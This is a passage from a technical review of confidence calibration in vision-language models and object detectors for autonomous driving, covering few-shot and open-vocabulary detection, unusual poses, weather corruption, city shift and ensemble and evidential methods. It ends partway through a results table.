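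The averages hide large differences between datasets. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) reports an average ECE of 13.84 on unseen classes after tuning with CoOp. Tuning raised the error from 6.55 to 28.44 on aircraft models and from 3.31 to 12.50 on car models, but lowered it from 3.42 to 1.83 on pet breeds.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

CoOp trains with the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the correct class scores high and all others score low. The picture vectors are fixed, so training lowers the loss by moving the text vectors, and it pushes them apart. Wang and colleagues measured the average distance from each class's text vector to its nearest neighbours. CoOp increased this distance for both the few-shot and the unseen classes, because all class names share the tuned vectors. When the text vectors are further apart, the best match leads the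 others by more, and the softmax turns the larger lead into a higher score. Accuracy also rises on the few-shot classes, but not on the unseen ones.

Accuracy on unseen classes falls by 12.6 points in Wang and colleagues' results, although they describe it as "nearly unchanged". This loss seems to matter more than the rise in scores. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average score and accuracy, so the average score on unseen classes was at least 69.7% before tuning (74.3 − 4.6) and at most 76.3% afterwards (61.7 + 14.6), a rise of at most 6.6 points. Even at their old level, the scores would be at least 8 points too high on average, because the tuned model makes more mistakes.

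KgCoOp has the opposite problem and is underconfident on the few-shot classes. It penalizes moving the class vectors away from where untuned CLIP had them. This protects the unseen classes, but confidence on the few-shot classes doesn't rise enough to match the improved accuracy.

### Repairing the scores during training

Wang and colleagues wanted to hold the unseen classes in place while leaving the few-shot classes free to move. Their method, dynamic outlier regularisation, uses words as stand-ins for the unseen classes:

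1. Take nouns from WordNet, a database of more than 150,000 English words, and remove the names of the few-shot classes.
2. Keep the nouns that untuned CLIP considers most similar to the few-shot classes.
3. In each training step, draw some of these nouns at random and add a penalty of 1 minus the average cosine similarity between their tuned and untuned text vectors.

This lowered the ECE on unseen classes from 14.58 to 6.49 and recovered most of the lost accuracy. KgCoOp still does better on unseen classes, so this method's advantage is that it is well calibrated on both seen and unseen classes. When Wang and colleagues removed all the test classes from the noun list, the ECE was 6.77, so the method doesn't depend on the list containing them.

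They also tried the reverse, using exactly the names of the unseen classes as the nouns. The error fell to 4.34, slightly below that of untuned CLIP. They treat this as a theoretical limit, since one isn't supposed to know the unseen classes in advance, and they warn that training can overfit to a short fixed list. That assumption is too strict for road objects. A team with no pictures of wheelchairs still knows the word and could add it to the list, along with "ambulance" and "rollator". Nobody seems to have tested this on driving data.

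Tuning the image side of CLIP appears to harm calibration less than CoOp does. On four of the datasets, two such methods had average ECEs of 6.99 and 6.71 on unseen classes. CoOp's average on the same four datasets in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* works out at 19.2.

### A second measurement

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, reran CoOp on the same 11 datasets, also with 16 examples per class. They found an ECE of 12.45 on unseen classes, which confirms the main result.

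On the few-shot classes they measured an average ECE of 6.35, twice the error Wang and colleagues found, and they describe the model as underconfident on these classes. Much of the difference comes from the aircraft dataset, where the ECE was 25.70 at an accuracy of 35%. Without it, the average is 4.4. If the error on aircraft were all underconfidence, the model's average confidence there would be about 10%, but untuned CLIP's was at least 25%. Tuning with cross-entropy should raise confidence, so the model was more likely overconfident on aircraft. It therefore remains unclear whether CoOp generally makes the model underconfident on few-shot classes.

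Sharifdeen and colleagues propose a repair with two extra terms in the loss. One uses the margin m, the lead of the correct class over the best wrong one before the softmax. It rewards a large average margin and penalises variation between pictures:

−α · mean(m) + β · variance(m)

The other term keeps the average position and spread of the class vectors close to those of untuned CLIP. The table compares the results on CoOp with those of two corrections that don't change the training. Distance-aware calibration, from the 2024 paper, sets the temperature for each unseen class according to how far its text vector is from those of other classes.

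| Correction applied to CoOp | ECE, few-shot classes | ECE, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.35 | 12.45 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.96 | 9.45 |
| Distance-aware calibration | – | 7.00 |
| Sharifdeen and colleagues | 2.93 | 4.79 |

For the few-shot classes, fitting a single temperature makes confidence as reliable as the new loss does, provided the team has held-out labels to fit it. The new loss helps on unseen classes, where no such labels exist. The model tuned with it gives reliable confidence scores on those classes, but its accuracy is 69.3%, compared with 74.3% for untuned CLIP.

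The benefit on unseen classes seems to come from preserving the text vectors. With MaPLe, another tuning method, Sharifdeen and colleagues report an average error of 5.09 for the margin term alone, but the ten values in that row average 6.15, the same as MaPLe without any repair. Adding the second term, which preserves the text vectors, reduced the error to 4.48. The lack of improvement from the margin term alone fits the explanation by Wang and colleagues, since increasing the margins also increases them for wrong answers.

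If a driving team tunes a model on a few examples of strollers and police cars and then also uses it to detect wheelchairs, which were not in the few-shot set, the team should distrust the wheelchair scores most. The size of the error on the road is unknown because none of the 11 datasets contains driving scenes. Each test picture also shows one of the listed classes, whereas a detector has to deal with background, partly hidden objects and badly placed boxes.

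### Few-shot classifiers without text

Other research trains classifiers on many small tasks, much like the meta-learning detectors. A typical task has five classes with one or five labelled pictures each. *Bayesian Evidential Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (Linghu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) lists the ECE of several methods on two sets of everyday pictures, mini-ImageNet and the larger tiered-ImageNet.

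| Method | mini-ImageNet, 1 shot | mini-ImageNet, 5 shots | tiered-ImageNet, 1 shot | tiered-ImageNet, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Baseline | 0.45 | 14.69 | 8.11 | 25.32 |
| DeepEMD | 1.65 | 2.19 | 1.42 | 3.65 |
| MQDA | 33.56 | 13.86 | – | – |

Meta-Baseline's calibration got much worse with more examples. Its accuracy on tiered-ImageNet rose from 51.2% with one example to 68.6% with five. If the calibration error is entirely underconfidence, its average score was 43.1% with one example and 43.3% with five, so the scores barely changed as accuracy improved, as happened with KgCoOp. Linghu and colleagues don't report the direction of the error, but another of their results also suggests underconfidence. Label smoothing, a training method that holds scores down, raised the one-shot calibration error of a larger Meta-Baseline on tiered-ImageNet from 8.66 to 13.70.

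Some classifiers look almost perfectly calibrated when they learn from few examples. *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference* (2019) compares five methods with one example per class and reports calibration errors from 0.8 to 4.1 points. *Accelerating Convergence in Bayesian Few-Shot Classification* (2024) reports an error of 0.5 points on bird images with five examples per class.

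The 2019 comparison covers 15,504 tasks, one for each way to choose five classes from the 20 in the test set. A classifier could be overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others, and still have a small calibration error when the tasks are pooled. A company has only one task, its own list of rare objects, and can infer little about it from the average.

Some of the low errors also depend on labels that a company wouldn't have. *Gaussian Process Meta Few-shot Classifier Learning via Linear Discriminant Laplace Approximation* (2021) fits a temperature on 3,000 tasks from the test set and measures the error on another 3,000. *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (2021) fits the temperature on separate validation tasks, which is closer to real use. It also gives errors without a fitted temperature, and the 33.56 may be one of these. The paper introduced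 MetaQDA, presumably the MQDA in the table, and claims better calibration than competing methods.

Few-shot methods also don't all err in the same direction. In *Bayesian Exploration of Pre-trained Models for Low-shot Image Classification* (2024), which adapts pretrained models to ImageNet, three of the four methods tend towards underconfidence and one towards overconfidence. A team therefore can't apply a standard discount to few-shot scores and has to measure how reliable they are.

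### What pulls a detector's scores up and down

Beemelmanns and colleagues did the closest study of driving detectors, using nuScenes, but they studied distribution shift rather than classes learned from a few examples. From what we know about how few-shot detectors work, some factors may make their confidence more reliable and others less.

Bias towards the common classes lowers the scores for strollers, because a detector trained only on those classes treats strollers as background. *Generalized Few-Shot Object Detection without Forgetting* (2021) shows pictures in which such a detector ignores objects from new classes, even though the objects are obvious to people.

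In *Few-Shot Object Detection with Model Calibration*, Fan, Tang and Tai studied the part of Faster R-CNN that proposes image regions and scores how likely each is to contain an object of any kind. They found that these scores are almost always high for common classes but vary widely between images for few-shot classes, even for objects of the same class. Correcting the average score wouldn't remove this variation.

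Sometimes a detector gives an object a low score for the correct class and a high score for a wrong one. *Spatial Reasoning for Few-Shot Object Detection* (2022) reports that a detector trained without cows classifies them as dogs, horses or sheep. Few-shot training has to correct these errors, and if it only partly succeeds, a police vehicle may get a low score as a police vehicle and a high one as a car.

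Overfitting to a few examples raises a detector's confidence scores. In cross-entropy training, the gradient for a class's output is s − y, where s is the current score and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so for the correct class it reaches zero only when the score is exactly 1. Even after a detector classifies all ten training strollers correctly with scores of 0.9, training keeps pushing the scores towards 1, and the ten examples don't show where it should stop. New strollers that resemble the training ones may then get very high scores too, whether or not ten examples justify them.

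The proposed boxes are also worse in few-shot training. According to *Few-Shot Object Detection with Proposal Balance Refinement* (2022), 72.4% of them had an IoU between 0.4 and 0.6 with the real object, compared with 49.4% during training on common classes. The classifier is therefore trained mostly on boxes that cover the object poorly, and can overfit to them.

TFA's balanced training set also tends to raise scores for police vehicles, because they appear in it as often as cars. Suppose 9% of police vehicles and 1% of cars have the same ambiguous appearance. In a balanced set, nine out of ten vehicles that look like this are police vehicles, so the correct police-vehicle score is 0.9. On roads with 100,000 cars and 100 police vehicles, 1,000 cars and 9 police vehicles look like this, so the correct score is below 0.01. The example simplifies real training, where most proposed areas contain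 only background, but it shows that a classifier perfectly calibrated on its training mix can be badly overconfident in traffic.

The stronger influence probably varies by class. Little else on the road looks like a wheelchair, so the detector may mostly confuse it with background and score it too low. For police vehicles, the imbalance of a thousand cars to each police vehicle matters more. Without measurements, this is only a guess.

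### Papers that use "calibration" in another sense

Many papers on few-shot detection mention calibration, but most of them don't check whether scores match accuracy. Fan and colleagues use "model calibration" to mean correcting the bias towards the common classes and towards the few training examples. They report that it raises average precision on COCO from 11.3 to 15.1. *Towards Few-Shot Object Detection Through Dual Calibration* (Ong, Liu and Han, 2024) deals with traffic scenes, and its "calibration" adjusts the detector's features and predictions so that it generalises better to classes with few examples. *Knowledge Distillation and Distribution Calibration for Few-Shot Object Detection* (Yang, Tian and colleagues) and *Proposal Distribution Calibration for Few-Shot Object Detection* (2022) also use the word for correcting bias.

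The two aims can conflict. *Detecting Everything in the Open World* (2023) observes that boxes of common classes get higher scores than those of unseen classes and push them out of the results. Its "probability calibration" divides each score by πᵞ, where π reflects how often the class appears in the detector's own results and γ sets the strength of the correction. If γ = 0.5 and a class makes up 1% of the results, its scores are multiplied by ten, so 0.05 becomes 0.5 and 0.2 becomes 2. The new values may rank rare objects better, but a value of 2 can't be a probability. In the police vehicle example, raising the rare class's scores would make the overconfidence worse.

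*ProCal* (Hong, Kim and Lee, 2026) also changes the ranking. It estimates how much of an object a proposed box contains and how much the box resembles background, then uses both estimates to rank well-placed boxes of unseen classes higher.

One of these papers, *Fractal Calibration for long-tailed object detection* (2024), evaluates both senses of calibration. It distinguishes "logit calibration", which aims to improve rare classes, from confidence calibration. Its method is a form of logit calibration, but it also lowered LaECE₀, a measure of confidence calibration error, by 1.9 points on LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs with more than a thousand classes. So correcting the bias against rare classes doesn't have to make confidence scores less reliable, at least in long-tailed training, where the detector uses all available labels.

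### Scores that depend on size and wording

An open-vocabulary detector needs no few-shot training, so it avoids overfitting to ten example strollers, but its scores have other problems. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three such detectors on eight COCO classes, with 80 pictures per class. They used the same prompt wording throughout ("a dog") and compared the average scores of small objects (area below 32 by 32 pixels) and large ones (at least 96 by 96).

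| Detector | Average score, small objects | Average score, large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.180 | 0.520 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.085 | 0.279 |
| YOLO-World | 0.145 | 0.615 |

With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a stroller one metre high and long covers about 20 by 20 pixels at 50 metres and 100 by 100 at 10 metres. If these averages held on the road, Grounding DINO's score would rise from about 0.18 to 0.52 as the car approached, and a system that discards detections scoring below 0.3 would typically miss the stroller until the car was fairly close. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 40 metres between those two distances in about three seconds.

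Detectors make more mistakes on small objects, so lower scores for them can be justified. But across 56,630 Grounding DINO detections, Soon and Hsieh found that scores were lower than accuracy justified in every size group, by 38 percentage points for small objects and 21 for large ones. They counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the object enough, regardless of class.

The difference between small and large objects is less certain than it appears from these two figures. The ECE, which weights each score bin by its number of detections, was 10.2 points for small objects and 11.0 for large ones, so by this measure they are about equally miscalibrated. An average gap of 38 points over all detections is incompatible with an ECE of 10.2, so the 38 is presumably an unweighted average over score bins.

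Soon and Hsieh explain that small objects score lower because the detector averages features over an object's area. With fewer pixels, more noise remains in the average, so it matches the text vector less closely. They trace this to CLIP's training on whole pictures, an explanation that fits Grounding DINO less well because its training matches individual boxes with words. They ruled out the possibility that large objects score higher because less of them is hidden, but they did not rule out differences in resolution or background clutter. The effect also appeared on LVIS, where the link between size and score was strongest for the rare classes.

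Their correction raises the scores of small objects by a fixed formula, s^(1/T) with T = 1.28, which turns 0.18 into 0.26. They estimate T from how widely the scores vary in each size group, which requires no labels. The ECE for small objects fell from 10.2 to 4.7 points. In pictures with both small and large objects, the ten highest-scoring detections included 41.5% of the small objects present, up from 34.7%, but average precision fell from 50.0 to 47.6 because more false detections also moved up.

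The wording of the prompt affects confidence about as much as the object's size does. For the same large objects in the same pictures, Grounding DINO's average score was 0.40 when Soon and Hsieh asked for the class by name, such as "a dog", and 0.19 when they asked for "an object". The boxes were equally well placed with both prompts. Similarly, a driving team could get lower scores by using the single prompt "an emergency vehicle" for ambulances, police cars and fire engines than by using a specific prompt for each.

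Wording can also change which detections rank highest. Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, searched for prompts that find cowpea flowers in photographs of fields. Grounding DINO reached an average precision of 4.1 with "a flower" and 16.9 with "flower". OWLv2, a successor of OWL-ViT, reached 0.1 with "a flower" and 35.0 with "a closed bud", although the targets were flowers. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so raising or lowering them all together couldn't have produced these changes. The best prompt also differed between detectors. A threshold or post-hoc correction that a team fitted for "stroller" may therefore be wrong for "pushchair", and the team would need new held-out labels to find out.

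## Does calibration survive unusual arrangements, new places and bad weather?

Objects from a class that a detector usually recognizes can still appear in forms that its training data lacks, such as a truck lying on its side, a pedestrian in heavy snow or a bus in another country. The detector will probably make more mistakes in all these cases, and its confidence scores stay calibrated only if they fall as much as its accuracy does. Researchers have measured calibration in bad weather and in new cities. No one appears to have published such measurements for unusual poses and arrangements on the road, so the evidence there comes from image classifiers and from counts of missed objects.

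### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 objects from road scenes, including a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light, at random angles and positions. They gave the pictures to Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of the poses. Turning an object by 8 to 10 degrees sometimes changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

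The classifier's scores fell in the random poses, but not nearly enough. In 36 ordinary views per object, it was right 83% of the time with an average score of 0.78, so it was slightly underconfident. In the random poses, its typical score was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong. It was right only 3% of the time in these poses, so a score of about 0.2 was far too high. A threshold of 0.3 would still remove most of these errors, but not the more dangerous ones with scores of 0.7 or above. Alcorn and colleagues found those throughout the range of poses, spread over 797 different wrong classes.

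The 3% overstates how bad the problem would be on a road, because the random poses include upside-down buses and objects far from the camera. But the problem isn't limited to one classifier, since about three quarters of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on other photographs. Adding strange poses of the 30 objects to the training data didn't help much with other objects of the same classes, so a team can't expect to fix the problem by adding a few examples of overturned trucks.

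Newer networks cope better with rotated objects. EfficientNet, the most robust of 37 networks in an earlier comparison, failed on 14.5% of random rotations. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and other networks on rotated objects, with two names to choose from for each. People were right 98.9% of the time and the best of five vision networks 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because EfficientNet had misidentified them. On the others, the best network reached 82%.

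Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older general-purpose model, reached 97.7% accuracy, while the GPT-4 and Claude models in the test lost a lot of accuracy on rotated objects. A neural network can therefore recognize objects in strange poses. But Ollikka and colleagues measured only accuracy, on synthetic objects without a background, so we don't know whether Gemini's confidence would be reliable when it is wrong.

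Even ordinary changes of pose affect detection on real streets. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested detectors trained on street images of pedestrians and found that they missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in other stances. Such people are often waiting at a crossing. Hiding lower-body joints, as a parked car does, raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head.

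Miss rates alone can't show whether the scores are miscalibrated, since a detector may be right to give a half-hidden person a low score. They do show that the pedestrian class includes both easy and hard cases. A correction fitted to all pedestrians together could be accurate on average and still wrong for people who stand still, just as pooling classes hides errors on strollers.

Flashing emergency lights can also make detection scores for police cars and ambulances unstable. In *PaniCar* (2025), they made four detectors' scores for the same vehicle fluctuate widely, at times falling below a reasonable detection threshold. Post-hoc calibration can't smooth this out, because it converts each score separately. If a vehicle's score jumps between 0.2 and 0.9 from frame to frame, the corrected score will jump too, even though the vehicle is present in every frame. A tracker can bridge short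 gaps in detection.

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

Image classifiers can sometimes name an object correctly after someone has removed it from the picture, because they can infer it from the background. Alcorn and colleagues used a plain background for this reason. A detector that relies on the surroundings might give a traffic cone a high score at the edge of a lane and a low one on the roof of a car.

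A detector can still find an object placed in an unexpected spot. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserted objects into real camera images, directly in the vehicle's path, to test whether driving models would react. An off-the-shelf detector found the object in 99.3% of about 51,000 images, with slightly lower rates for smaller and more distant objects. The driving models still often failed to react, so the weak point in these tests came after detection. The 99.3% figure doesn't show how well the detector's confidence scores matched its precision.

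An accurate score can also mislead the planner. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes a simulated scene with a stop sign printed on a billboard. A detector that reports "stop sign, 0.95" has recognised the picture correctly, but the car shouldn't stop. Whether this counts as a calibration error depends on whether the annotators label printed signs. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that the study tested on finding anomalies, classified the billboard as normal and described it as a useful safety reminder.

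### An early measurement of confident errors

The clearest early evidence on calibration concerns unusual members of known classes. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) trained image classifiers on part of each class and tested them on the rest. One classifier learned to tell cats from dogs using some breeds and was tested on others. Another learned to recognise gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59 and was tested on children and older people. A third learned to sort animals into four groups (mammals, birds, fishes, and reptiles and amphibians) and was tested on new species.

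The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. The last column averages the scores of ten networks, each corrected with temperature scaling.

| Task | Familiar examples, uncorrected | Unfamiliar, uncorrected | Unfamiliar, temperature scaling | Unfamiliar, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.3 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Cat or dog | 1.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Animal group | 4.8 | 18.7 | 11.8 | 8.0 |

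In the gender task, the share of wrong answers rose from 2.8% for familiar ages to 14.7% for unfamiliar ones. If the calibration error was entirely overconfidence, average confidence fell only from 98.5% to 96.2%. Answers with at least 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong for unfamiliar ages as for familiar ones. Li and Hoiem explain that training controls the output only where there are training examples, so nothing keeps confidence reasonable elsewhere.

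Temperature scaling helped on unfamiliar examples, although the temperature came from familiar ones. It didn't help enough, since the best temperature for the unfamiliar examples was higher. Li and Hoiem therefore tried to raise the temperature for each picture according to how unfamiliar it looked:

T(x) = T₀ + T₁ · novelty(x)

The novelty value ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from a separate method for spotting unusual inputs. Fitting T₀ and T₁ on held-out familiar pictures usually gave a T₁ of zero, because those pictures contained too little novelty to measure its effect. When some unfamiliar pictures were used for the fitting, the method beat both plain temperature scaling and the ten networks in the gender task. The paper recommends collecting a small held-out set from a different source than the training data. A driving team could do this by labelling a few drives from another city.

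### Driving detectors under snow, fog and sensor faults

Beemelmanns and colleagues made the most complete measurement on driving data. They trained two 3D detectors on nuScenes, one using six cameras and one using lidar, measured D-ECE for each of the ten benchmark classes, then averaged the results. They counted a box as correct if its centre was within 2 metres of the true centre. They fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation data and tested them on the other 60%.

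The tests for bad conditions used MultiCorrupt, which applies ten kinds of simulated damage to nuScenes recordings at three levels of severity. The detailed results list five kinds for the camera detector (snow, fog, motion blur, excessive brightness and darkness) and six for the lidar detector. The calibrators were fitted only on clean data, with no examples of snow or fog.

| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
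|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression, all classes together | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Temperature scaling per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Platt scaling per class | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Calibration got worse under corruption in every row. With the correction that worked best on clean lidar data, calibration error almost quadrupled, from 1.9 to 7.1, but it was still much lower than the uncorrected lidar detector's error on clean data.

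Isotonic regression fitted separately for each class lowered the camera detector's calibration error under corruption by 43% and the lidar detector's by 69%, even though the conditions were new. A single correction for all classes lowered the camera detector's error by only 8%, from 13.0 to 12.0. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the corrected detectors' calibration under corruption as "close to that of the uncalibrated model", which is fair for the camera detector with a single correction but not for the corrections fitted per class.

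Even on clean data, the shared correction lowered the camera detector's error by only 13%, so its poor result also has little to do with the weather. The classes need different corrections, which a single correction can't provide in any conditions.

Corruption added about 4.5 points to the camera detector's error, with or without per-class isotonic regression. The correction removed much of the error on clean data but none of the error that corruption added. For the lidar detector, the correction also reduced the added error, from 7.0 points to 5.2. This agrees with the earlier result from Oksuz and colleagues, in which corrections fitted on nuImages removed more than half of the error on BDD100K. Lowering overconfident scores probably helped here too, since the uncorrected lidar detector was overconfident on clean data.

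The statement fits better if the confidence score should also reflect how accurately the detector places the box. By that measure (LaECE), the camera detector's error under corruption was 29.1 without correction and 24.3 with per-class isotonic regression. Most of this error was already present on clean data, where the values were 27.2 and 22.9.

These results apply only to the ten benchmark classes, and the detectors had trained on plenty of labelled objects from each. The study didn't test strollers or police vehicles as separate classes, objects outside those ten classes, or a detector adapted from a few examples. Fitting a separate correction for each class worked best, but a team with only ten labelled strollers can't fit one reliably. For the lidar detector, isotonic regression used 1,364 parameters over the ten classes at one threshold, or about 136 per class.

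### Lowering scores where the input looks unfamiliar

An ordinary correction gives the same output for a score of 0.9 in sunshine and in snow. To change this, Beemelmanns and colleagues developed density-aware calibration, which also takes into account how much an object resembles those in the training data. The detectors in the study work with 900 "queries", each of which ends up as a vector of 256 numbers that describes one possible object. The method uses these vectors as follows:

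1. Run the detector on the training data and keep the vectors that led to correct detections.
2. For each class, fit a model of how these vectors are distributed. The model gives a high density to vectors like those it was fitted to and a low density to others.
3. For a new object, compute the density of its vector under each class's model and combine the results into one value.
4. Subtract the average of that value on the calibration data and divide by its standard deviation. The result, z, is about 0 for a typical object and −2 for one that is two standard deviations less familiar.
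5. Use z together with the score to compute the corrected score.

For temperature scaling, the fifth step replaces the fixed temperature T with

T(z) = T · (1 + γ · tanh(s · z))

The tanh function outputs values between −1 and 1, so the temperature can change by at most a fraction γ in either direction. The fitted value s determines how quickly the temperature changes with familiarity. With γ = 0.2, the value used in the study, a temperature of 1.5 can rise to at most 1.8. A raw score of 0.9 would then become 0.77 instead of 0.81. The limit prevents extreme corrections, but in this example it also means that the score drops by only 4 percentage points even for an object unlike anything in the training data.

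Isotonic regression has no single parameter to adjust in this way, so the method combines the score p and the familiarity z into a new value, u = w₁ · p + w₂ · z + b, and fits the isotonic regression to u instead of p. An unfamiliar object with a score of 0.9 can then receive the same corrected score as a familiar one with a score of 0.8.

The gain was small when each class already had its own correction. Under corruption, the lidar detector's D-ECE fell from 7.1 to 6.9 and the camera detector's from 7.4 to 7.2. These figures are averages, and the table for the lidar detector shows that D-ECE fell in some cases and rose in others.

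| Lidar corruption | Isotonic regression per class | Density-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Fog | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Motion blur | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Fewer laser beams | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Fewer points | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Spatial misalignment | 11.0 | 9.3 |

The density-aware version was worse in snow and fog, the two weather conditions in the test. Its advantage comes almost entirely from its results under two sensor faults. D-ECE ignores the direction of an error, so we can't tell whether the method lowered the scores too much or too little in snow. For the camera detector, the density-aware version was better in darkness (6.5 against 8.4) and worse in fog and motion blur.

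Li and Hoiem's failed experiment suggests one reason for the small gain. Density-aware calibration also uses only clean data to learn how much weight to give familiarity. That weight need not be zero, because some clean objects are less typical than others, such as those that are far away or partly hidden. But familiarity may relate to errors differently in snow than it does in clean data. A few labelled drives in snow might help more than a better density model, though nobody seems to have tested this for driving detectors.

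Familiarity helped much more when one isotonic regression covered all classes, lowering the lidar detector's error under corruption from 15.7 to 10.0. The error on clean data also fell, from 9.9 to 5.2, so most of the improvement under corruption can't come from recognising bad weather.

Familiarity also helped more with the position of the boxes. Both detectors estimate the uncertainty in each box's position, which gives a range for the true position. Beemelmanns and colleagues checked how often the true position fell within ranges meant to contain it a set share of the time, such as 10%, 50% or 90%, and averaged the differences between the actual and intended shares. For the lidar detector with an ordinary correction per class, corruption raised this error from 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points. Using familiarity reduced it to 4.0.

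Running the density models takes about 9 milliseconds for 300 objects on a data-centre graphics card, and a simpler density model that is almost as good takes 0.6 milliseconds. The second step is the harder requirement for rare objects because it needs a separate model for each class. Ten labelled strollers are very little data for estimating a distribution over 256 dimensions. If a new stroller differs from those ten, its density could be low only because the team has so few examples, and the method would then wrongly lower its score.

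### From Boston to Singapore

A new city changes the context of a scene as well as its appearance. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors that move from one dataset to another, separates changes in appearance, such as light or sensor type, from changes in context, such as the layout of the scene, the size and density of objects, and what typically hides them. The survey requires a detector's calibration error to stay below a set limit in the new place. Checking this takes labelled images from there, but many of the adaptation methods in the survey assume that the new images are unlabelled.

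Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector on nuScenes data from Boston and tested it on nuScenes data from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. In this test, they made all corrections separately for each class.

| Correction | D-ECE in Singapore | LaECE in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 26.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5 | 25.7 |
| Platt scaling | 6.3 | 24.9 |
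| Isotonic regression | 5.1 | 24.7 |
| Density-aware isotonic regression | 3.6 | 21.8 |

Corrections fitted on Boston data still worked in Singapore, where isotonic regression halved the calibration error. Adding familiarity lowered the error by a further 1.5 points, a much larger improvement than it gave on corrupted images. This may be because objects in a new city vary in how familiar they are, as they do in clean data, whereas darkness or fog affects the whole image.

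The study doesn't report the same detector's error in Boston, so it's unclear how much of the error comes from the move. The camera detector trained on both cities had an error of 3.0 on clean data with isotonic regression, so 5.1 looks like a moderate increase, although the two detectors had different training data. The result also covers only one pair of cities, recorded with the same set of sensors. A move that also changes the sensor could have a larger effect on calibration, as it does on accuracy.

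The uncertainty estimates for box positions did worse in Singapore, with an error of 8.4 points, compared with 3.5 under corruption and 1.5 on clean data. Familiarity lowered the Singapore error only slightly, from 8.6. Beemelmanns and colleagues still call their method's performance robust, and argue that the geometry of objects changes little between places. But a planner that uses these estimates to decide how much room to leave around a car could be considerably off in a new city, even when the class scores are fairly reliable.

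### Asking several networks

Another approach, called a deep ensemble, is to train several networks from different random starting points and average their scores. Their outputs mostly agree on familiar inputs but may differ on unfamiliar ones, in which case averaging lowers the confidence. Dropout sampling imitates this with a single network by running it several times and randomly switching off some of its units each time.

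Ensembles gave the best overall results in Li and Hoiem's experiments, but averaging is harder for detectors than for classifiers, which all score the same picture. Two detectors may report different numbers of boxes in slightly different places, so an ensemble has to match the boxes that belong to the same object before averaging them.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested ensembles of six detectors and dropout sampling with six runs on nuScenes, grouping nearby boxes of the same class. Neither method improved calibration, even on clean data.

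| Method | Camera, D-ECE | Camera, mAP | Lidar, D-ECE | Lidar, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single uncorrected detector | 8.6 | 38.3 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| Dropout sampling | 9.5 | 36.9 | 16.5 | 51.8 |
| Ensemble | 9.1 | 33.2 | 16.0 | 50.8 |

The grouping tended to merge traffic cones or barriers that stood close together, and using twelve detectors or runs instead of six didn't solve the problem. The procedure also discarded any box without a matching box from another run, so it removes a rare object that only one of the six detectors recognises. Two methods that build calibration into training also failed to improve on the uncorrected detectors in most cases.

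Ensembles can work well with fewer classes and less crowded scenes. In *EvCenterNet*, Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on KITTI with three classes (cars, pedestrians and cyclists). An ensemble of five networks lowered the calibration error from 5.8 to 1.7 but reduced the speed from 20.6 to 4.1 frames per second. Dropout sampling left the calibration error at 5.8.

Neither study shows whether ensembles keep a driving detector calibrated in new conditions. Nallapareddy and colleagues tested their KITTI detectors on two other driving datasets, but reported only accuracy for those. The results on nuScenes under corruption don't include ensembles or dropout sampling. The evidence for using ensembles on unfamiliar inputs therefore comes mainly from image classifiers.

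### Evidential detectors

Evidential learning tries to get a similar signal from one run of one network. The network puts out an amount of evidence e for a class and an amount ê against it, both at least 0. From these it computes a probability p and an uncertainty u:

p = (e + 1) / (e + ê + 2)

u = 2 / (e + ê + 2)

With 9 units of evidence on each side, p is 0.5 and u is 0.1. With no evidence, p is still 0.5, but u is 1. An ordinary score of 0.5 could mean either that an object looks half like a pedestrian or that it looks like nothing in the training data. Training adds a penalty for evidence that supports wrong answers. On KITTI, the evidential detector from Nallapareddy and colleagues had a calibration error of 4.5, lower than the single ordinary detector's but higher than the ensemble's. It ran at 18.7 frames per second.

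In *Ev-YOLO*, Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026) trained an evidential version of YOLOv8 on KITTI and tested it, without further training, on nuScenes and on MUSES, a dataset with severe weather. The test covered only cars and pedestrians.

| Detector | Measure | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
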